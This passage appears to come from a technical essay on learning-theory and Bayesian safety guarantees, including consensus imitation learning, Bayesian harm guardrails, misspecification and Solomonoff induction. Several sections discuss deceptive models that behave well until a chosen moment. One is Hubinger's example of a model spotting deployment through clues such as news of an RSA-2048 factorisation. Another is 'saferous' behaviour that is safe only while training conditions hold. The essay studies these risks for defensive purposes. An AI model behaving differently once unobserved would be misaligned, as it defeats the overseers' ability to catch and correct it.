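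Their first experiment fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on political articles that all had a progressive or conservative slant. An automatic judge rated 82.0% of the model's paired answers as even-handed before this training and 49.8% afterwards, so the pretrained model did not correct the bias. The researchers then trained another copy on the same articles, adding a label to each prompt that described the slant. This copy scored 64.8% when tested with the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in training. Randomly shuffled labels gave 49.4%. The judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, so it may have favoured some habits of style.

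The second experiment used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model to judge whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the imagined evaluator was. If those values were evenly spread, both responses earned 1 on average, so the reward favoured neither for a model without information about the evaluator's suggestibility. The model accepted 47.4% of wrong answers before training and 47.9% afterwards, so the pretrained prior preserved a fault that the reward did not penalise.

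The model accepted only 21.6% of wrong answers on average when labels gave the evaluator's suggestibility and the test used a strict label outside the training range. Results varied by seed. Six of the nine runs learned to respond strongly to the label, while the other three kept the original model's tendency to agree. Harris and colleagues tested the models straight after this training, so it is unclear whether the improvement would survive another round of training.

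## Guarantees that assume the right model is in the class

Pretraining experiments show the direction in which a prior shifts a model's behavior, but they do not bound how often the model will misbehave. Learning theory and Bayesian statistics provide such bounds, most of which depend on what the model class contains.

### What a learning guarantee covers

Suppose a class H contains a finite number of hypotheses, and a learner has n examples drawn independently from one source. For a hypothesis fixed in advance, the chance that its error rate on the sample differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). But the learner chooses its hypothesis after seeing the data, so the difference has to be small for every hypothesis at once. Adding up the chances for all |H| hypotheses gives at most 2|H| × exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with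 probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

|true error − training error| ≤ √[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

The bound depends on the class size only through its logarithm, so a very large class can still have a useful guarantee. With 361 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about 7 percentage points. This is essentially the bound Wilson uses, with equal prior probability for every hypothesis.

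An infinite class also has a guarantee if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For the two-weight threshold unit it is 2, because the unit can give (1,0) and (0,1) any pair of labels but can compute only six functions, too few for the eight labellings of three inputs.

Sterkenburg stresses that these guarantees are relative to the class. The learner probably does almost as well as the best hypothesis in H, but that hypothesis may be bad. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example of how bad it can be. An unknown function f maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to the same range, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. The learner knows that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. One class contains every function of the form a₁x + a₀, and another contains every function of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class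 has 19² = 361 members, one of which fits all three observations. The straight-line class fits them with f(x) = x, which predicts f(0) = 0, while the cubic class fits them with f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, which predicts f(0) = 9.

With 1,000 examples, both classes have the same 7-point guarantee. But if the true function is f(x) = x, every function in the cubic class agrees with it on at most three of the 19 inputs. When all inputs are equally likely, every function in that class is wrong at least 84% of the time. The guarantee still holds because the training error will also be close to 84%, which will alert the learner to the problem. But the learner can't use the guarantee to choose a class in advance.

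Realizability assumes this difficulty away by supposing that some hypothesis in H has a true error of zero. The learner can then insist on a perfect training score. A hypothesis with a true error above ε gets n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis with a perfect score has a true error of at most

[ln|H| + ln(1/δ)] / n

With 361 hypotheses and 1,000 examples, the bound is 0.9%, compared with the earlier gap of 7 points. But it limits only the average error on inputs from the same source as the training data. A safety guarantee has to cover rare, harmful actions in situations that training may not have sampled.

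### Acting only where plausible models agree

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proved a guarantee of this stronger kind in their 2021 paper *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their learner imitates a demonstrator, such as a person, in an environment that never resets. It has a prior over models of the demonstrator, and at each step it does the following:

1. It updates the posterior using the demonstrator's past actions.
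2. It keeps the models whose posterior weight is above a threshold α.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of those models gives.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to act instead.

Suppose two models remain. One predicts that the demonstrator will turn left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and the other gives 0.9 and 0.1. The learner turns left with probability 0.7, turns right with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.2. If any remaining model, including the true one, gives an action zero probability, the learner never takes that action on its own.

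The learner does not imitate the demonstrator exactly while it is still asking. If the first model is true, the chance of a left turn is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 rather than 0.7, because the demonstrator may also turn left when asked. The probability of any action is at most the demonstrator's probability multiplied by one plus the probability of asking, so an action that the demonstrator would never take keeps a probability of zero. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use such limits to show that events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator.

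These guarantees require the true model's posterior weight to stay above the threshold α. If its prior weight is w, the chance that its posterior weight ever falls below α is at most α/w. This follows from Ville's inequality, because when the true model generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior weight never rises on average. If w is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, a developer who wants 99% confidence has to set α at about 10⁻⁸. As many as 100 million models could then be above the threshold and have a veto. If w is zero, no threshold works, because the true model's posterior weight is always zero.

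The prior weight of the true model also determines how many times the learner may have to ask the demonstrator. In the simplest case, every model predicts a definite action. The learner keeps each model that has a prior weight of at least w and has matched all the demonstrator's answers so far. Prior weights sum to at most 1, so there are at most 1/w such models. The learner asks only when their predictions differ, and each answer eliminates at least one model, so it asks fewer than 1/w times. This limit is about a million questions for w = 2⁻²⁰, and it is too large to be useful for w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

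Demonstrators who act partly at random are harder to learn from, because one answer may not eliminate any model. For such demonstrators, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda bound the expected sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking. The sum is finite, so questions become rare, but the bound grows as the true model's prior weight shrinks. Developers don't know this weight, so they can't be sure they have set the threshold low enough.

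### Hostile models with more weight than the true one

Christiano accepted that this kind of argument settles how many questions a Bayesian learner needs to ask a deterministic person, but he doubted that the number would be manageable. Ordinary data soon rule out models that make ordinary mistakes, leaving the true model, with weight w, and any hostile models that match its predictions perfectly until a chosen moment. If the hostile models have a total weight of v, up to v/w of them can each weigh as much as the true model. Their predictions can diverge from the true model's one model at a time, so the learner may need v/w more answers.

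Christiano gave significant probability to this ratio being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. It could be that large if his indirect models, which describe an agent reasoning about the world, are 100 bits shorter than a direct description of it. At a billion answers per second, 2¹⁰⁰ answers would take about 40 trillion years.

A commenter suggested a prior that would reduce the ratio. It would favour short descriptions of the laws of physics, but easily computed rules for connecting physics to the learner's observations. A hostile model would then gain nothing from a short way to pick out the learner's place in the world. Christiano was wary of relying on such a design, because an attacker could exploit whatever the designers got wrong. The commenter thought most flaws would be harmless, since a prior that favoured attackers from oddly structured universes would lead them to target universes with the same oddities.

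Christiano also pointed out that training a neural network resembles a search for the MAP estimate, and that efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Running every plausible hypothesis could multiply the computation by the same ratio v/w. He asked whether it is safe for a learner to stop and wait for an answer, since many aligned systems might stop at the same time.

Hubinger's more basic objection was that the true model protects the learner only if it has a veto, and ordinary training returns a single model that nothing can veto. If the search finds a deceptive model more easily, having a correct one elsewhere in the class doesn't help. The commenter proposed training several networks from different random starting points to get a set of plausible models. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process are likely to behave very similarly. Even if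 the runs were independent, and 99% of runs returned a deceptive model, ten runs would have less than a 10% chance of including an aligned one.

The commenter then suggested training a predictor only on artificial worlds drawn from a prior and rewarding it for asking when it is unsure. If realizability holds, the real world is one more draw from that prior, so the predictor could not tell deployment from training. If it behaved well in n artificial worlds, each lasting as long as the planned deployment, its chance of failing in deployment would be at most roughly 1/n.

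Hubinger thought a useful system could tell training from deployment because it would have access to text from the internet, including the date and other clues. It could even wait for news that someone had factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. Developers can't stage that event in training without factoring the number themselves. Hubinger agreed that, on the commenter's definition, the difficulty lay in realizability, and he seriously questioned whether that assumption could apply in practice.

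### Blocking actions that might be harmful

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, uses a set of plausible models of the world instead of models of a demonstrator. A separate agent proposes actions. A guardrail estimates the probability that each action would violate a safety specification and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

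The estimate has to be cautious because averaging over the posterior can hide a serious risk. This can happen, for example, when three theories of the world disagree about a proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The average probability of harm is 0.9%, but if C is true it is 60%. A guardrail that keeps every theory with a posterior probability of at least 0.005 and uses the highest risk any of them predicts will block the action. If the minimum is 0.05, the guardrail drops C and estimates the risk at 2%. As long as the true theory is among those kept, the real risk can't be higher than the estimate.

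Bengio and colleagues prove one version of this result for independent examples, where the posterior eventually settles on the true theory, and another for examples that are not independent. The guardrail needs no demonstrator and can be used to supervise an untrusted agent. But someone has to specify what counts as harm, and the class has to contain a correct theory of how actions cause it. Lowering the minimum gives more protection against unlikely theories, but it also lets one far-fetched theory block useful actions. The researchers leave open how to turn these results into practical guardrails.

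Ebtekar and colleagues cite more recent work in this direction, including *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) and Cohen and Hutter's earlier work on pessimistic agents. Both aim to stop very capable agents from taking dangerous new courses of action on their own. They rely on the uncertainty about the environment that even an ideal Bayesian predictor must retain.

### What Bayesian learning does when every model is wrong

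Posterior probabilities sum to one even when every model is wrong, so a learner can become certain of a false model. Suppose a demonstrator chooses left or right by tossing a fair coin, and the class contains only two equally wrong models, which put the probability of left at 40% and 60%. Each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% model by 1.5, and each right turn divides them by 1.5.

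With a threshold of 10⁻⁸, the consensus learner drops one model as soon as one direction leads the other by 46 answers. For a fair coin, this takes about 2,100 answers on average. Only one model then remains, so the learner makes no more queries and stays biased towards a direction set by chance.

A nearly correct model can lose its veto in a similar way. Suppose a safe model and an unsafe one start with equal weight, but the safe model's log loss is 0.0005 nats higher per answer because it slightly mispredicts a harmless habit of the demonstrator. The safe model's posterior weight will fall below 10⁻⁸ after about 37,000 answers. If the demonstrator is complicated, as a person is, every model developers can write down will probably have errors of this kind.

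In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017), Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen reported a more surprising failure. In one example, they used Bayesian inference to fit 100 points with polynomials of degree up to 50. The class contained the correct curve, a flat line at zero. About half the points lay exactly at (0,0), and the rest were scattered around the line with random noise. The only false assumption was that the noise had the same strength everywhere.

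The posterior average was a wiggly curve that predicted badly, even though the points at (0,0) fit the flat line perfectly and should have helped. Inference on the noisy points alone worked well. In the larger experiments, the posterior moved to worse models with more parameters as the amount of data grew.

This happens because a mixture of wrong curves can predict the data better than any single curve in the class. When curves all pass near (0,0) but disagree elsewhere, their average prediction is less spread out at zero than away from it. This matches the uneven noise, which no single model can represent. The posterior therefore gives more weight to curves that improve the mixture's predictions, even though each is further from the truth than the flat line.

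Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. In the polynomial example, their method chose η ≈ 0.4, so 100 points counted as about 40, and the fit was good. But weakening the evidence also slows the elimination of bad models, and the proofs about consensus and guardrails use ordinary Bayesian updating. The example also shows that the likelihood has to describe the noise correctly, even when the class includes the right function.

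### Simple classes and simple models

A broad class is less likely to leave out the truth, but a preference for simple models within it needs its own justification. Sterkenburg uses classical learning theory to justify preferring simple classes, rather than simple models within a class. The argument, which doesn't assume that the world is simple, is that a learner who wants a strong guarantee should choose a class with a small capacity to fit arbitrary labels, as far as prior knowledge of the problem allows.

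*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* argues that explanations of deep learning have shifted without acknowledgement. They now attribute good generalisation to a preference for individual models that are simple in some sense, for example because they have small weights, a smooth output or a short description. The paper finds no theorem that links any such property of a single model to generalisation, so these explanations rely on the label "simplicity" where earlier ones relied on a proof.

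A class of models can be simple when its individual models are not, and the reverse. The guarantee for the 361 cubics is tighter than it would be for a larger class of straight lines, however complicated each cubic is. The functions sin(αx) each have only one adjustable number, but the class they form has infinite VC dimension.

Wilson's bound is tighter for a hypothesis with a higher prior probability, but it holds for any prior fixed before seeing the data, so it isn't the missing theorem. A researcher could give half the prior to one arbitrary function with a million-bit description. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that function's test error would exceed its training error by at most 0.6 percentage points. The bound would be the same for a function with a short description and the same prior probability. Whether the function also fits the training data depends on the process that generated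 the data.

Noisy labels also limit how tight a bound can be for networks that fit their training data perfectly. If even the best possible classifier would be wrong 10% of the time, a network with no training errors has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between training and true error, however much data it was trained on. No valid upper bound on that gap can therefore be below 10 points.

### Whether a universal prior escapes the problem

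Ebtekar and colleagues think algorithmic information theory can supply a justification. They start from Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all programs, and let the programs read a store q of everything the learner can already access, such as code libraries and the web. A predictor counts as accessible if a short program that can read q produces it. The prior then favours accessible predictors rather than ones that are simple in an absolute sense.

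As with any universal prior, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor in the mixture by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends on that predictor's weight. The bound holds for every sequence, including those that no program in the mixture would generate, so it does not assume realizability.

Their main theorem shows that the mixture's excess loss is at most the information that the rival's code contains about the data beyond what is in q, plus a constant. The code could contain a lot of such information if, for example, its programmer had somehow included next year's sports results. They also prove that no short program can reliably create this information, so developers have no realistic way to build a much better predictor than the mixture.

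Ebtekar and colleagues also discuss a theorem that assumes realizability. If a computable process generates the data, the mixture's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor by at most the complexity of the process given q. They consider this a weaker argument than the one that doesn't assume realizability, because q limits which predictors people can build but not how complicated the world is.

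Their paper appeared in September 2026, six months after Sterkenburg criticized the whole approach in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026). He builds on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor then has a loss of at least one bit at every step. But the sequence is computable, so some other computable predictor gets every bit right. Therefore, no computable predictor can do well on every computable sequence.

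Solomonoff's mixture escapes Putnam's argument only because no computer can calculate its predictions. A computer can approximate them, but it can't compute how close the approximation is. Once engineers adopt a rule for when to stop approximating, they have a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that every usable learner must have a restrictive inductive bias, and that researchers should study which data suit the bias of neural networks.

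Ebtekar and colleagues agree that the mixture is not a practical algorithm and defend it as an ideal for unlimited computation. One way to approximate it gives a program of n bits about 2⁻ⁿ of the computing time, so a 100-bit program gets about one part in 10³⁰. They nevertheless see evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate the ideal. Sterkenburg had already answered claims of this kind by arguing that, for any computable method, one can choose a universal computer and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Calling a method an approximation therefore explains nothing by itself.

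The choice of computer determines which programs are short, and for a finite data set it can change the probabilities without limit. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by putting every language that people already use into q. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the prior depends on what q contains, and people with different information will have different priors.

Even as an ideal, the mixture gives limited assurance of safety. The theorem covers log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by spreading its probability, but an agent often has to commit to one action. If the loss counts wrong choices, a sequence like Putnam's can make the universal predictor wrong every time, while one of the two constant predictions, "always 0" or "always 1", would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, though they doubt that such sequences arise naturally.

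They also describe a problem that more training data can't solve. They call behaviour "saferous" if it is safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E holds throughout training but fails in deployment, training for safe behaviour reinforces saferous behaviour just as much. The theorem does limit the total loss, in bits, once deployment data are included, but a few serious mistakes can still fall within that limit.

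After a long run of zeros, a universal predictor that has learned continuously becomes almost certain that the next bit is 0. If it instead restarts with access to the old data only through q, the probability it assigns to a 1 never falls below a fixed minimum. A developer could use restarts to preserve some caution after a long record of safe behaviour, but the bound on total loss grows in proportion to the number of restarts.

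The mixture's guarantee also depends on keeping some weight on every competing predictor, so that an initially unlikely one can gain most of the weight when the data favour it. A training procedure that returns one low-loss network discards the others, so the proof no longer applies to it.
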